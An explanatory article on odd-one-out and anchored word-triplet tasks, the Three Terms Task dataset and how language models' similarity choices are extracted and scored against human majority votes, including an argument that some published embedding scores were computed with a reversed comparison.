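# Agreement between language models and people on odd-one-out word triplets, and how it is calibrated against agreement among people

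## What does a word triplet ask, and what does one answer reveal?

A word triplet is a set of three words that researchers use to find out which are closest in meaning for a person or a language model. In one triplet, the anchor is "cat", and the task is to choose which of two targets, "rat" or "meow", is closer to it. Most people choose "meow". *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared people with 32 small and mid-sized language models on such triplets. All 17 of the models that had only learned to predict text chose "rat" in this one.

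This triplet is an extreme case, which Linhardt and colleagues took from those on which people agreed strongly, and all 17 models gave the other answer. Neither answer is wrong, because cats and rats are both animals, meowing is something cats do, and the phrase "closer in meaning" does not specify which link should count. People may rely on association here, and models on type. A single answer shows that one distance is shorter than another. How much follows from that depends on the exact question the researcher asked.

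### Choosing instead of rating

The older way to measure closeness in meaning is to show people two words and ask for a number, say from 0 to 10. But one person's 7 is another's 8, some people keep to the middle of any scale, and the same person's ratings change over time. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) measured how much they change. Crowdworkers rated how positive or negative words and short phrases are on a nine-point scale, and saw 180 of the items again minutes to days later. They changed their own score in 37% of the repeats, by 1.27 points on average.

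They also collected the same number of judgements in a comparative form, in which workers saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. To compare the methods, they randomly split each method's answers in half, scored every term from each half separately, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for the comparative form and 0.95 for the rating scale, and the comparative form needed only 30% as many answers to reach 0.95. The gap was wide on awkward items such as positive phrases containing a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the comparative form reached 0.79 and the rating scale 0.17.

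The experiment concerned sentiment, with four items at a time, so it supports word triplets only by analogy. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), annotators used the same four-item method to judge how related pairs of sentences are, partly because "related" has no agreed boundary and the only guide is the intuition of fluent speakers. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2016), in *Lens Depth Function and k-Relative Neighborhood Graph*, call it "widely believed and accepted" that people judge similarity more reliably on a relative scale than on an absolute one. This belief has more indirect support than direct. Asking only for a choice also has the advantage of using no rating scale, so nobody has to align one rater's scale with another's.

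A single choice doesn't record how strong the preference was. Someone who finds "meow" obvious and someone who is nearly guessing leave the same record, and the strength of the preference shows only when many people answer the same question. The number of triplets also grows quickly with the number of words. Avery, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Taste Metaphors Ground Emotion Concepts Through the Shared Attribute of Valence*, studied 51 words for tastes, colours and emotions. Those words form 1,275 pairs (own calculation) but 20,825 triplets, and it took 1,059 participants to cover every triplet twice.

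A third word also gives the comparison a context. A rater who sees only two words has to guess what sort of closeness the researcher has in mind. Borghesani, Armoza and colleagues (2023), in *The Three Terms Task*, give the example of choosing a match for "coffee". "Cup" is the right choice if the alternative is "plate", but "bean" may be a better choice than "cup". Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*. A person might pair "tomato" with "milk" if the third item is "table", since both are food, but perhaps not if it is "wine", because milk and wine are both drinks.

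Neither example requires any shift in meaning, because both answers follow from one fixed order if "bean" is always closest to "coffee", "cup" second and "plate" third. A stronger claim is that the third word changes how close the other two seem by drawing attention to some of their features and away from others. Avery and colleagues come close to this claim when they describe the third word as the context in which people compare the other two. The difference matters for anyone using the answer to one question to infer the answer to another.

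### Two forms of the question

Researchers use triplets in two forms. In an odd-one-out question, participants choose the word least like the other two. *VICE* (2022) gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. The participant compares all three pairs and picks the most similar, which leaves the third item as the odd one out. Zheng and colleagues point out that choosing the odd one out is therefore the same as choosing the closest pair. In an anchored question, participants choose which of two words is closer to a third, the anchor. In the version Linhardt and colleagues describe, raters say whether A or B is closer in meaning to the anchor, C.

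Random guessing is right a third of the time on an odd-one-out question and half the time on an anchored one. A score of 60% is therefore about 27 points above chance on odd-one-out questions but only 10 points above chance on anchored ones (own calculation), so any comparison of accuracies between the two forms should account for this difference.

Either form works with pictures or words. Zheng and colleagues showed photographs without captions, while Avery and colleagues showed written words, such as "green", "blue" and "sour", where most people would pick "sour" as the odd one out. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) notes that a triplet study can use only words, so researchers can give the same questions to a language model.

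### What one answer settles

Let d(i, j) be the distance in meaning between words i and j. For Kleindessner and von Luxburg, k is the odd one out of i, j and k when d(i, k) > d(i, j) and d(j, k) > d(i, j). Each inequality answers an anchored question. With i as the anchor, j is closer to it than k is, and with j as the anchor, i is closer to it than k is. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, therefore count one odd-one-out answer as evidence on two anchored comparisons. The answer doesn't settle the third comparison, which has k as the anchor. If "sour" is the odd one out of "sour", "green" and "blue", we still don't know whether it is closer to "green" or to "blue".

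An anchored answer only partly determines the odd one out. Suppose A is chosen over B as closer to the anchor C, so that d(C, A) < d(C, B). Then B and C cannot be the closest pair, so A cannot be the odd one out. The odd one out could still be B, if A and C are the closest pair, or C, if A and B are.

Leaving ties aside, three distances can stand in six orders, and each order fixes the answer to every question about the triplet.

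| Pairs, from closest to farthest | Odd one out | Closer to "cat" | Closer to "rat" | Closer to "meow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–rat, cat–meow, rat–meow | meow | rat | cat | cat |
| cat–rat, rat–meow, cat–meow | meow | rat | cat | rat |
| cat–meow, cat–rat, rat–meow | rat | meow | cat | cat |
| cat–meow, rat–meow, cat–rat | rat | meow | meow | cat |
| rat–meow, cat–rat, cat–meow | cat | rat | meow | rat |
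| rat–meow, cat–meow, cat–rat | cat | meow | meow | rat |

The human majority chose "meow" for "cat", which is consistent with three of the six orders. In two of them "rat" is the odd one out, and in the third it is "cat". The answer alone doesn't rule out that third order, but common sense does, since hardly anyone would pair "rat" with "meow" and leave out "cat".

All of this rests on two assumptions about the person answering. The first is that distance is symmetric, so that "cat" is as far from "rat" as "rat" is from "cat". Victor and colleagues stress that human judgements need not be symmetric, and they derive a test in which people judge the same three words three times, with each word in turn as the anchor. If people put "cat" closer to "rat" than to "meow", "rat" closer to "meow" than to "cat", and "meow" closer to "cat" than to "rat", their preferences are circular, and no symmetric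 distance can produce them. Failing the test is informative, but passing it is only weak evidence of symmetry, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular and random answers would therefore pass three times in four (own calculation).

The other assumption is that a person's judgement of a comparison does not depend on the setting. Victor and colleagues say the conversion from odd-one-out answers depends on this assumption. It could fail even with the same three words on the screen. Someone asked about "cat" may think of cats and what goes with them, whereas someone looking for the odd one out may look for a category that two of the words share.

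### Are the two forms equivalent?

As the table shows, a single odd-one-out answer narrows the six possible orders to two, a single anchored answer narrows them to three, and neither determines the other in general. The two framings of the triplet task are therefore not equivalent for a single answer, although Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) describe them as "equivalent" in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*.

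The statement may well hold in the weaker sense that, with enough data, both forms could lead to much the same map of concepts. Studdiford and colleagues use the answers to place each concept as a point in a space, with concepts judged similar close together, and then compare the human map with each model's. The human map came from 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements, and each model's map from 35,000 anchored ones. If distances are symmetric and stable, anchored answers with each of the three words as the anchor give the full order of the distances, and so the odd one out. An odd-one-out answer leaves one comparison open, but other triplets that contain the same words can settle it indirectly.

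Whether they do for real people has to be tested, and the check that Studdiford and colleagues report does not test it. They used anchored human judgements of 77 concepts to build two maps, one with the algorithm behind the human map and one with the algorithm behind the model maps. The two maps matched almost perfectly (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), which is good evidence that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. But both maps came from the same anchored answers, so the check did not compare the two forms of the question. A direct test would give comparable groups of people the same triplets in both forms.

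The Three Terms Task (3TT) uses the anchored form, although the literature often groups it with odd-one-out tasks as a "triplet task". Borghesani and colleagues put the anchor word at the top of the screen and two target words below it, in random left-right order, and asked which target was closer in meaning to the anchor. 3TT is a public set of 10,107 computer-generated triplets, 2,555 of which have human answers. It supplied the data for gamma, the score Linhardt and colleagues used to test whether a model's margin of preference follows the level of agreement among people.

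For much of 3TT, asking for the odd one out would probably have revealed something quite different. Borghesani and colleagues ran the triplets through 14 older word-vector models. In 6,808 triplets, about two thirds of the set (own calculation), at least half of the models that could handle the words placed the two targets closer to each other than to the anchor. With "bag" as the anchor and "pharmacy" and "lump" as the targets, 13 of the 14 models did this. For those models, "bag" is the odd one out, and the anchored question compares the two weaker similarities in the triplet. People may judge many of these triplets differently.

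Levels of agreement on the two forms are not comparable either, because they measure different judgments and can differ even when the similarities are the same. Zheng and colleagues model odd-one-out choices by making the chance of picking a pair proportional to the exponential of its similarity. With invented similarities of 2 for "pharmacy" and "lump", 1 for "bag" and "pharmacy", and 0 for "bag" and "lump", the rule predicts that 67% of people name "bag" as the odd one out. In the anchored question, people choose between only the two pairs that contain "bag", and the same rule predicts that 73% choose "pharmacy" (own calculation).

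### How a model can choose without answering

A pretrained model has been trained only to predict text, so it may well continue a question with another question. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches such a model to follow requests and reply in a chat format. Linhardt and colleagues put the triplet question in words only to their 15 instruction-tuned models. For the 17 pretrained models that "chose" the rat, they derived the choice from distances between word vectors instead of asking the question.

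A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The idea is older than today's language models and is based on the observation that words with similar meanings appear near similar words. *Natural Language Processing* (Singh, 2024), a set of university lecture slides, describes a simple version that uses a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell shows how many times the row word appears near the column word, for instance within four words of it. The row is the word's vector.

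Take just two columns, "tail" and "night", and some invented counts. Let "cat" be (3, 4), "rat" (4, 3) and "meow" (0, 15). One way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For "cat" and "rat" it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, and for "cat" and "meow" it is 3 × 0 + 4 × 15 = 60. By this measure "meow" wins, but only because its vector is long. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

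cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The lengths are 5, 5 and 15. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It is 24/25 = 0.96 for "cat" and "rat", and 60/75 = 0.80 for "cat" and "meow". Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so "rat" is 0.04 from "cat" and "meow" is 0.20 from it, which makes "rat" the choice.

In a modern language model, training sets the numbers in a word's vector, which are no longer counts, and there are far more of them. Studdiford and colleagues list 4,096 per vector for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. A word also has many vectors, because the text passes through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other words, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms each vector on its own, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. "Cat"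 has a different vector at each of these points, and its nearest neighbour can change between them. For the triplets on which every pretrained model disagreed with people, Linhardt and colleagues used the layer of each model that matched the human majority most often, and "rat" was still closer.

Cosine distance is symmetric by definition, and Linhardt and colleagues fed each word to the pretrained models separately, so the vector for "cat" is the same whatever the targets are. The two assumptions that are doubtful for people therefore hold exactly for these vectors. In the example with invented counts, "rat" and "meow" are 0.40 apart, which puts the triplet in the first row of the table and determines the answers to all four questions. Three vectors can never give circular preferences, although people and models that answer in words can.

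## How are the triplets built, and what can simple baselines score on them?

A computer program generated the triplets in 3TT, using word vectors to choose the words. In most triplets, this method makes one target the more likely answer before anyone has judged them. A model's score on 3TT therefore means little without the scores of very simple methods for comparison.

### From object names to triplets

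Borghesani and colleagues took their anchors from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects with everyday English names. To measure how concrete a word is, they used ratings from an existing survey of 37,058 English words, on a scale up to 5. Their word vectors came from fastText, which learned one fixed vector per word from about 16 billion words of Wikipedia, web pages and news.

The program made 12,000 triplets from two templates. In 10,000 of them, all three words had to be nouns with a concreteness above 4.5, so 3TT mostly tests words for physical things. In the other 2,000, the threshold was only 1, which let in abstract nouns. For example, one triplet has "prism" as its anchor and "refraction" and "mentality" as its targets. The noun filter missed some words that aren't nouns, such as "telephonic", "fingerlike" and "jabbed", which all appear as targets.

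For each triplet the program went through three steps:

1. It picked an anchor that fitted the template, preferring words it had used little so far. If it found no suitable object name, it could fall back on a word from an earlier triplet.
2. It ranked the permitted words by their closeness to the anchor in the fastText vectors, chose a position either near the top of the ranking or further down, and took a random word within five places of it. That word became the first target.
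3. It subtracted the first target's vector from the anchor's, ranked the permitted words by their closeness to the result, and took one of them at random as the second target.

The subtraction pushes the second target away from the first. If the vectors of the anchor and the first target are equally long and separated by an angle θ, their difference is 90° − θ/2 from the anchor and 90° + θ/2 from the first target (own calculation). For example, if the first target is 40° from the anchor, the program searches for the second target around a direction 70° from the anchor and 110° from the first target. Whenever θ is below 60° (a cosine above 0.5), the first target is closer to the anchor than this direction is. The two targets tend to be the farthest apart of the three pairs. Real triplets follow this pattern only roughly, because the program ranks words by a variant of cosine similarity and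 the vocabulary may have no noun near that direction.

Borghesani and colleagues then removed 1,635 duplicates and 241 triplets in which the anchor was also one of the targets. That should leave 10,124 triplets, but the published set has 10,107. Overlap between the two groups would leave more than 10,124, so the paper does not account for 17 removals, though these don't affect anything important.

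### The triplets that people judged

People judged about a quarter of the triplets. To choose which ones, Borghesani and colleagues first had their 14 older word-vector models pick the odd one out in every triplet. These models are static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and they did not include the fastText vectors used to generate the triplets. A triplet qualified for human judgement if at least six of the models contained all its words and the words also appeared in the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a large set of human ratings used as a baseline below.

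The researchers also wanted triplets on which the embeddings disagreed. They called a triplet controversial if the votes for the two targets differed by less than 30% of all votes. When all 14 embeddings voted, that means a split of 9 to 5 or closer (own calculation). Of the 2,555 judged triplets, 1,396 (55%) are controversial and 456 are uncontroversial, with a difference above 70%. The difference averaged 49% in the full set, so controversial triplets were probably much rarer there. The paper's abstract gives the number of judged triplets as 2,255, which must be a typing error because the percentages in the text only work out with 2,555.

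The votes came from 1,322 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, between May and November 2021. They had to be in the United States or Canada and have a good record on the site. Their average age was 40, and 1,248 came from the United States, so the "human" choice in 3TT is largely that of American online workers. Each triplet received 17 to 49 votes, with an average of 25.6. That makes about 65,000 votes, or 50 per person (own calculation). Each person was asked for only 45, so some must have taken part more than once.

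Raters were told to give the first answer that came to mind and to guess if necessary. After each choice, they marked any word they did not know, could flag a word as offensive, and rated how close each pair of words was on a scale without labels. These ratings help show whether people were choosing between targets that differed a lot or a little in closeness to the anchor. For "abacus", 22 of 24 people chose "calculator" over "chopstick", and the average ratings were 7.1 and 2.3 out of 9. For "jean", 21 people chose "denim" and 15 chose "pant", but both targets were rated close to the anchor, at 7.7 and 7.4.

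For their own analysis, Borghesani and colleagues dropped 30 triplets with a word that more than eight raters found offensive and 68 with a word that more than eight did not know, leaving 2,457. Linhardt and colleagues dropped only the 16 triplets with tied votes, leaving 2,539. Scores from the two papers are therefore based on slightly different sets of triplets.

### Random triplets and selected ones

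*THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements on the THINGS objects themselves, from 12,340 people who saw photographs instead of words. The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the collection covers less than half a percent of them (own calculation). The researchers sampled triplets at random, and most triplets have only one answer, so they had to show separate sets of 1,000 triplets to many participants to measure how consistent people are. 3TT has far fewer triplets but collects answers from multiple people on each, which is necessary for studying how much people agree.

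The two projects also handled careless answers differently. In the first release of the THINGS judgements, Zheng and colleagues excluded participants who answered unusually fast, showed a systematic bias or left answers empty, which removed 8.65% of the data. Borghesani and colleagues screened out problem words and let users of the data decide which raters to trust.

Unlike a photograph, a written anchor also doesn't show which sense of a word is meant. "Trolley", for example, can mean a streetcar or a shopping cart. When the targets were "streetcar" and "basket", 25 people chose "streetcar" and 7 chose "basket", and those 7 may have been thinking of a shopping cart.

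Random sampling gives a score that applies to the whole collection of objects, including the many triplets whose objects have little in common. People disagree on those, and even a model that always picked the majority answer would match only about 68% of individual answers. Random triplets also include easy ones, in which only two of the objects share a category.

Zheng and colleagues tested harder triplets, drawn from 48 objects in 48 different categories so that no two objects in a triplet were of the same kind. Four sets of vectors derived from text had scored between 40% and 49% on random triplets, where guessing gives 33%. On the harder triplets, each scored 7 to 9 points lower, and the weakest did no better than guessing. The vectors that Zheng and colleagues had fitted to human choices fell from 64% to 59%, although part of that drop may come from retraining them on less data. Scores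 on the triplet task can therefore differ by several points just because the triplets differ.

3TT selected its triplets differently, measuring difficulty by disagreement among 14 particular embeddings. When those embeddings split 7 to 7, exactly half of them are right, whatever people answer. On a controversial triplet where all 14 vote, between 5 and 9 are right. Such triplets make up more than half the set, and on them the embeddings' average score must lie between 36% and 64% (own calculation). A model that played no part in the selection has no such limit, so comparing a newer model with these embeddings on 3TT somewhat favors the newer model.

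The selected triplets are not necessarily hard for people. Given "coffeemaker" with the targets "creamer" and "hairdryer", the embeddings split 8 to 6, while people overwhelmingly chose "creamer".

### Two baselines above guessing

Random guessing scores 50% on an anchored question, while always picking the first-listed target scores about 70%. Linhardt and colleagues found that the human majority chose the first-listed target in 70% of the triplets, and they attribute this to how the program built them.

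Raters could not have used this shortcut, because the targets appeared on screen in random left-right order. A model's word vectors don't depend on the order either, and Linhardt and colleagues randomised it in their prompts. The 70% still matters as a measure of how well the generating procedure alone predicts human choices. A model that scores 65% has clearly learned something about words, but it matches people less often than the order in which the program wrote the targets does. Six of the 17 pretrained models in *Cat, Rat, Meow* fall below this 70% baseline even at their best layer.

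The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms do slightly better. They contain ratings of 39,707 words on 11 dimensions, which cover how people perceive what the word refers to through each sense and which parts of the body they use to act on it. A word's 11 ratings can serve as a very short word vector. According to Borghesani and colleagues, the norms agree with the human majority on 74.5% of triplets. They involve no learning from text, and they cover every word in the human judgements because only words in the norms qualified. Their score is less than five percentage points above the score for always picking the first target, though Linhardt and colleagues call them a strong baseline.

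Borghesani and colleagues also tried measures that give each word a single number, such as how pleasant it is, how familiar it is or how early children learn it. These scored between 48.7% and 55.5%, so having 11 dimensions of sense and action matters. The results also show that a measure with almost no relevant information scores near 50% on these triplets.

### Embeddings that score far below guessing

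The scores of the 14 static embeddings are harder to explain. The published figures range from 79.8% down to 12.9%, and 11 of them are below 50%. Random guessing on 2,457 triplets would get about 1,229 right, rarely more than 50 above or below that (own calculation). The lowest-scoring embedding got 317 right. To be wrong so much more often than chance, it must contain a great deal of information about which target people choose.

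Some individual votes are just as strange. The table shows eight examples from Borghesani and colleagues, with votes for the first target given first.

| Anchor | First target / second target | Embeddings | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| trolley | railway / lollipop | 1–13 | 30–2 |
| cream | ice / lavender | 0–14 | 27–1 |
| radio | broadcaster / telephonic | 0–13 | 20–2 |
| ship | deck / courier | 0–12 | 19–5 |
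| mallet | chainsaw / tambourine | 14–0 | 14–5 |
| candle | lamp / candlelight | 0–14 | 10–23 |
| fire | flood / charcoal | 0–12 | 3–28 |
| trolley | streetcar / shelf | 6–8 | 32–1 |

It is very hard to believe that 13 embeddings place "trolley" closer to "lollipop" than to "railway", because these embeddings reflect which words appear together in text, and "trolley" and "lollipop" rarely do.

Missing words lower the published scores a little, because every percentage in the ranking is out of 2,457 triplets, and a triplet counts as a miss if the embedding lacks one of its words. But missing words cannot be the main reason for the low scores. All 14 embeddings voted on "trolley", "railway" and "lollipop", so none of them lacked those words. If the 11 embeddings that scored below 50% were guessing whenever they had the words, and missing words explained the rest of the shortfall, an average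 of almost five embeddings would have to lack a word from each triplet (own calculation). The actual average across the full set is 1.5.

A reversed comparison would explain much more. If a program computes cosine similarity and then picks the target with the smaller number, as though it were a distance, it picks the farther target every time. This mistake is easy to make and would turn a good score into a bad one. The next table shows what each embedding would score with the comparison corrected, assuming it was reversed for all of them except the Reddit one. The last column is an upper bound, since some misses may come from missing words or tied votes instead.

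| Method and training text | Published score | At most, if reversed (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| sense2vec, Reddit | 79.8% | not reversed |
| fastText, Yahoo answers | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| fastText, Amazon reviews | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| fastText, Yelp reviews | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GloVe, Twitter, 25 numbers per word | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| GloVe, Twitter, 50 | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| GloVe, Twitter, 100 | 32.0% | 68.0% |
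| GloVe, Twitter, 200 | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, 50 | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, 100 | 24.9% | 75.1% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, 200 | 22.8% | 77.2% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia and news, 300 | 22.2% | 77.8% |
| GloVe, web pages, 300 | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| fastText, web pages, 300 | 12.9% | 87.1% |

GloVe is another method for learning word vectors from text, and sense2vec gives different senses of a word their own vectors. As published, the GloVe scores fall with every increase in vector length, and the two embeddings with the most web text score lowest. Borghesani and colleagues note both patterns, which are unexpected because longer vectors and more text normally help. If the scores are reversed, they rise with both. The Yahoo, Amazon and Yelp vectors stay near 50% either way, which is plausible because the paper credits them to work on text classification,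 a task that depends less on vectors capturing similarity in meaning.

The way the triplets were built supports the same conclusion. The program drew the first targets from a ranking of the anchor's neighbours in fastText vectors. The lowest-scoring embedding is also a fastText model, but it agrees with people on only 12.9% of triplets. Since people chose the second target in about 30% of triplets, this embedding can have picked the first target in at most 43%, even if every agreement was on a first target (own calculation). It would be odd for two fastText models to disagree so consistently about which words are neighbours.

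A reversal would also explain why, in about two thirds of all triplets, at least half of the embeddings reportedly placed the two targets closer to each other than to the anchor. The program had pushed the targets apart, so we would expect them to be the farthest pair in most triplets. If this comparison was reversed too, then they were the farthest pair for at least half of the embeddings in those two thirds. In the triplet with "bag", "pharmacy" and "lump" look much more like the farthest pair than the closest.

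The examples in the first table also make more sense in a reversed reading. Nearly all the embeddings would then match "trolley" with "railway", "cream" with "ice", "radio" with "broadcaster", "mallet" with "tambourine", "candle" with "lamp" and "fire" with "flood". People mostly chose the other target in the last three, but none of these matches is absurd for vectors that track which words occur together.

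Some votes don't fit this explanation. Thirteen of the 14 embeddings voted for "basket" over "streetcar" when the anchor was "trolley", yet they split 6 to 8 between "streetcar" and "shelf", which is strange whichever way the comparison ran. The vote on "cream" was unanimous for "lavender", so it includes the Reddit embedding, whose comparison was supposedly the right way round. Separate code may have handled that embedding, since it is the only sense2vec model of the 14, but this is also a guess.

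Borghesani and colleagues noticed part of the problem. Where the embeddings reached a majority, it matched the human majority in only 21% of triplets. They warn that this does not mean any single embedding is anti-correlated with people, but the individual scores show that at least ten of them are. The reversal is an inference from the published numbers. The analysis code is public on the Open Science Framework, and rescoring one of the GloVe tables against the human votes would settle the question.

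### What a reversal would change

The human votes would still be valid, and so would the results of Linhardt and colleagues, who computed their own distances from their own models. The choice of controversial triplets would hardly change either, because reversing all 14 embeddings leaves the size of every split the same, and leaving one out shifts a split by one vote.

The paper's conclusions about embeddings would no longer hold after a reversal. Borghesani and colleagues report that only the Reddit embedding beats the sensorimotor norms, and conclude that embeddings are still far from human-like representations of meaning. With the reversal, up to six of the 14 embeddings would beat the norms, and the ranking among the others would be almost inverted.

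If the targets are usually the farthest pair, the two forms of the triplet question would also relate differently, because the anchor would usually not be the odd one out. "Bag" would no longer be the odd one out for 13 of the 14 embeddings, and the anchored question would usually ask about the two stronger similarities in the triplet instead of the two weaker ones. Human data from *cneuromod-triplets* could help to check this. Licata, Bellec and colleagues (2023) showed 709 triplets from 3TT to four people in a brain scanner and asked them to pick the unrelated word, which is an odd-one-out question. Four people are too few to show how a larger group would vote, but their answers could show whether people tend to leave out the anchor or a target.

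The reversal changes what counts as a good score for a language model. A fastText table at 87% would beat all 32 models in *Cat, Rat, Meow*. The best layer of the best model agrees with the human majority on 82% of triplets, which looks like clear progress when compared with the norms at 74%. The different sets of triplets could not account for the table's lead, because it would still score about 84% if it got every additional triplet wrong (own calculation). An 82% score would then show that a language model has kept most of what a much simpler method already extracts from text.

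## How is a model's choice read out and scored?

Researchers can read a model's choice from its word vectors, from the text it writes when asked, or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. These methods can give different choices for the same triplet. Linhardt and colleagues used vectors for all 32 models and written answers for the 15 instruction-tuned ones.

### From vectors to a choice

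A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes vectors for each token. Linhardt and colleagues get from these vectors to a score as follows:

1. Feed the model one word on its own.
2. Record the vector of the word's last token after the attention layer and the MLP layer of each block, and in the residual stream at the end of the block.
3. At each of these points, average the vectors of all the words and subtract the average from every vector. This step is called centring.
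4. For each triplet, compute the cosine similarity between the anchor and each target. The target with the higher similarity is the representational choice.
5. Count how often this choice matches the majority choice. The fraction of matches is the choice accuracy at that point in the model.

When a word is split into several tokens, only the last token's vector can reflect the whole word, because these models process text from left to right. For instruction-tuned models, the word goes into the user's part of the chat format, which complicates comparisons with pretrained models.

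Words can be fed to a model singly or in context. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, always used context, either placing each word in 50 ordinary sentences and averaging the results or putting it in a prompt, such as a question about its meaning. When a word was split into pieces, they averaged the pieces instead of taking the last one. Feeding a word on its own avoids a sentence that favours one of its senses, but a single word is an unusual input for a model trained on running text.

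### Why centring can change the answer

Cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, where every number in the vector is zero. If all the word vectors lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small and partly reflect that shared direction.

In an invented example, the vectors are (5, 1) for "cat", (3, 1) for "rat" and (7, 3) for "meow", and the average over the whole vocabulary is (4, 0). The cosine is 0.992 for "cat" and "rat" and 0.979 for "cat" and "meow", so the choice is "rat". Subtracting the average gives (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). "Cat" and "meow" now point in the same direction (cosine 1) and "cat" and "rat" are at right angles (cosine 0), so the choice changes to "meow", even though the three points have kept their positions relative to each other.

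Real models have this kind of offset. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the average vector over the vocabulary grows from a length of 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. At the last layer, the typical distance from a vocabulary item to this average is 0.3 times the average's length. This ratio is 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma 2, a Google model family that Linhardt and colleagues also tested, so its offset is smaller relative to the spread of its vectors.

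Centring doesn't always help. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's vectors for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all the groups from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it in all three narrower comparisons, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The paper left the vectors uncentred because its analysis required the narrower comparisons. For 3TT, Linhardt and colleagues found that centring slightly improved most scores.

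The average also depends on the word list. The words in 3TT mostly name physical things, so subtracting their average removes some of what such words have in common. A list with more verbs or abstract nouns would have a different average, which would probably change some of the model's close choices.

### The rule for an odd-one-out question

Choosing the odd one out requires the similarities of all three pairs. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) measures them with cosine similarity, finds the most similar pair, and names the remaining item as the odd one out. It uses this rule to compare vision models with human judgements of the THINGS photographs, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies the rule to 162 models.

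Centring can also change this answer. In the invented example, "rat" and "meow" have the highest cosine of the three pairs before centring (0.997), so "cat" is the odd one out. After centring, "cat" and "meow" are the closest pair, so "rat" is the odd one out.

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a model's choice against individual human answers, whereas Linhardt and colleagues scored it against the majority choice. A model that always picks the majority choice scores 100% under the second method but not under the first.

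### From written answers to a choice

For the behavioural choice, Linhardt and colleagues asked each instruction-tuned model which of two words, the targets, is closer in meaning to a third, the anchor. They instructed the model to answer with exactly one of the targets, not the anchor or a full sentence. A program then removed special characters from the reply, lowercased it, and checked whether it was identical to one of the targets. Any other reply was invalid and counted as a miss. The order of the targets was random, and the reported score is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

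When invalid answers count as misses, a model's score depends on both how it judges similarity and how well it keeps to the answer format. If a model scores 70% and 7% of its answers are invalid, it agreed with people on 75% of the triplets it validly answered (own calculation). *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of two-choice questions about made-up words, excluded invalid answers instead. This separates the two abilities, but models may then be scored on different questions. One model, Minerva-7B, gave between 2,082 and 2,577 valid answers to nearly 3,000 questions, and the questions it failed to answer validly may not have been typical.

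Schiekiera and colleagues had models pick two related words from a list of 16, and asked again up to five times when a model broke the task's rules. They could use 97.5% of the intended answers. Retrying lets the models be scored on nearly the same questions, but it gives more attempts to models that break the rules more often.

Models that reason at length can also run out of tokens before they answer. Linhardt and colleagues gave two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, up to 2,000 tokens per triplet. Some replies repeated themselves until they reached that limit, so 22% of the smaller version's answers and 7% of the larger version's were invalid.

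Pretrained models can also answer in words. For these models, Studdiford and colleagues added "Answer:" to the end of the question to make an answer the natural continuation. For every model, they preferred written answers over vectors because these give people and models the same test, and because nobody has a general method for finding which part of a model holds knowledge comparable to a person's.

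Another option is to ask the model for a similarity score for each pair and compare the scores. Snelder, Huang and Bloem (2026), in *Prompting instruction-tuned LLMs for semantic similarity values*, found that such scores correlate better with human ratings when each pair has its own prompt. For triplets, separate prompts would avoid presenting the targets in a particular order, but the two scores could tie.

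### How much do order and wording matter?

Target order can be a serious problem in 3TT because the majority choice is the first-listed target in 70% of triplets. The table shows what four invented models would score (own calculation).

| Behaviour of the model | Original order | Reversed order | Random order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the first target | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
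| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Knows 40% of the answers, otherwise names the first target | 82% | 58% | 70% | 40% |
| Matches people on 70%, whatever the order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the original order, a model that can identify only 40% of the answers could match the best scores in the study. Random order removes this advantage, but the last two models then get the same score even though one of them depends heavily on position. Their scores differ when a triplet counts only if the model gets it right in both orders.

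Linhardt and colleagues compared scores from the original order, the reversed order and the both-orders count. Order made a large difference only for Alibaba's smaller Qwen models. For the other models, random ordering therefore masks little preference for one position.

The wording had a much larger effect. The researchers tried a minimal prompt with only the question, a partial prompt that also asked for exactly one word, and the full prompt. Under the minimal prompt, most models scored around 0. Naming a target at random would score 50%, so these scores can't measure knowledge of meaning. They are low because the matching rule rejects any reply that isn't identical to a target word. For example, "The word 'meow' is closer in meaning to 'cat'" gives a clear choice but counts as invalid.

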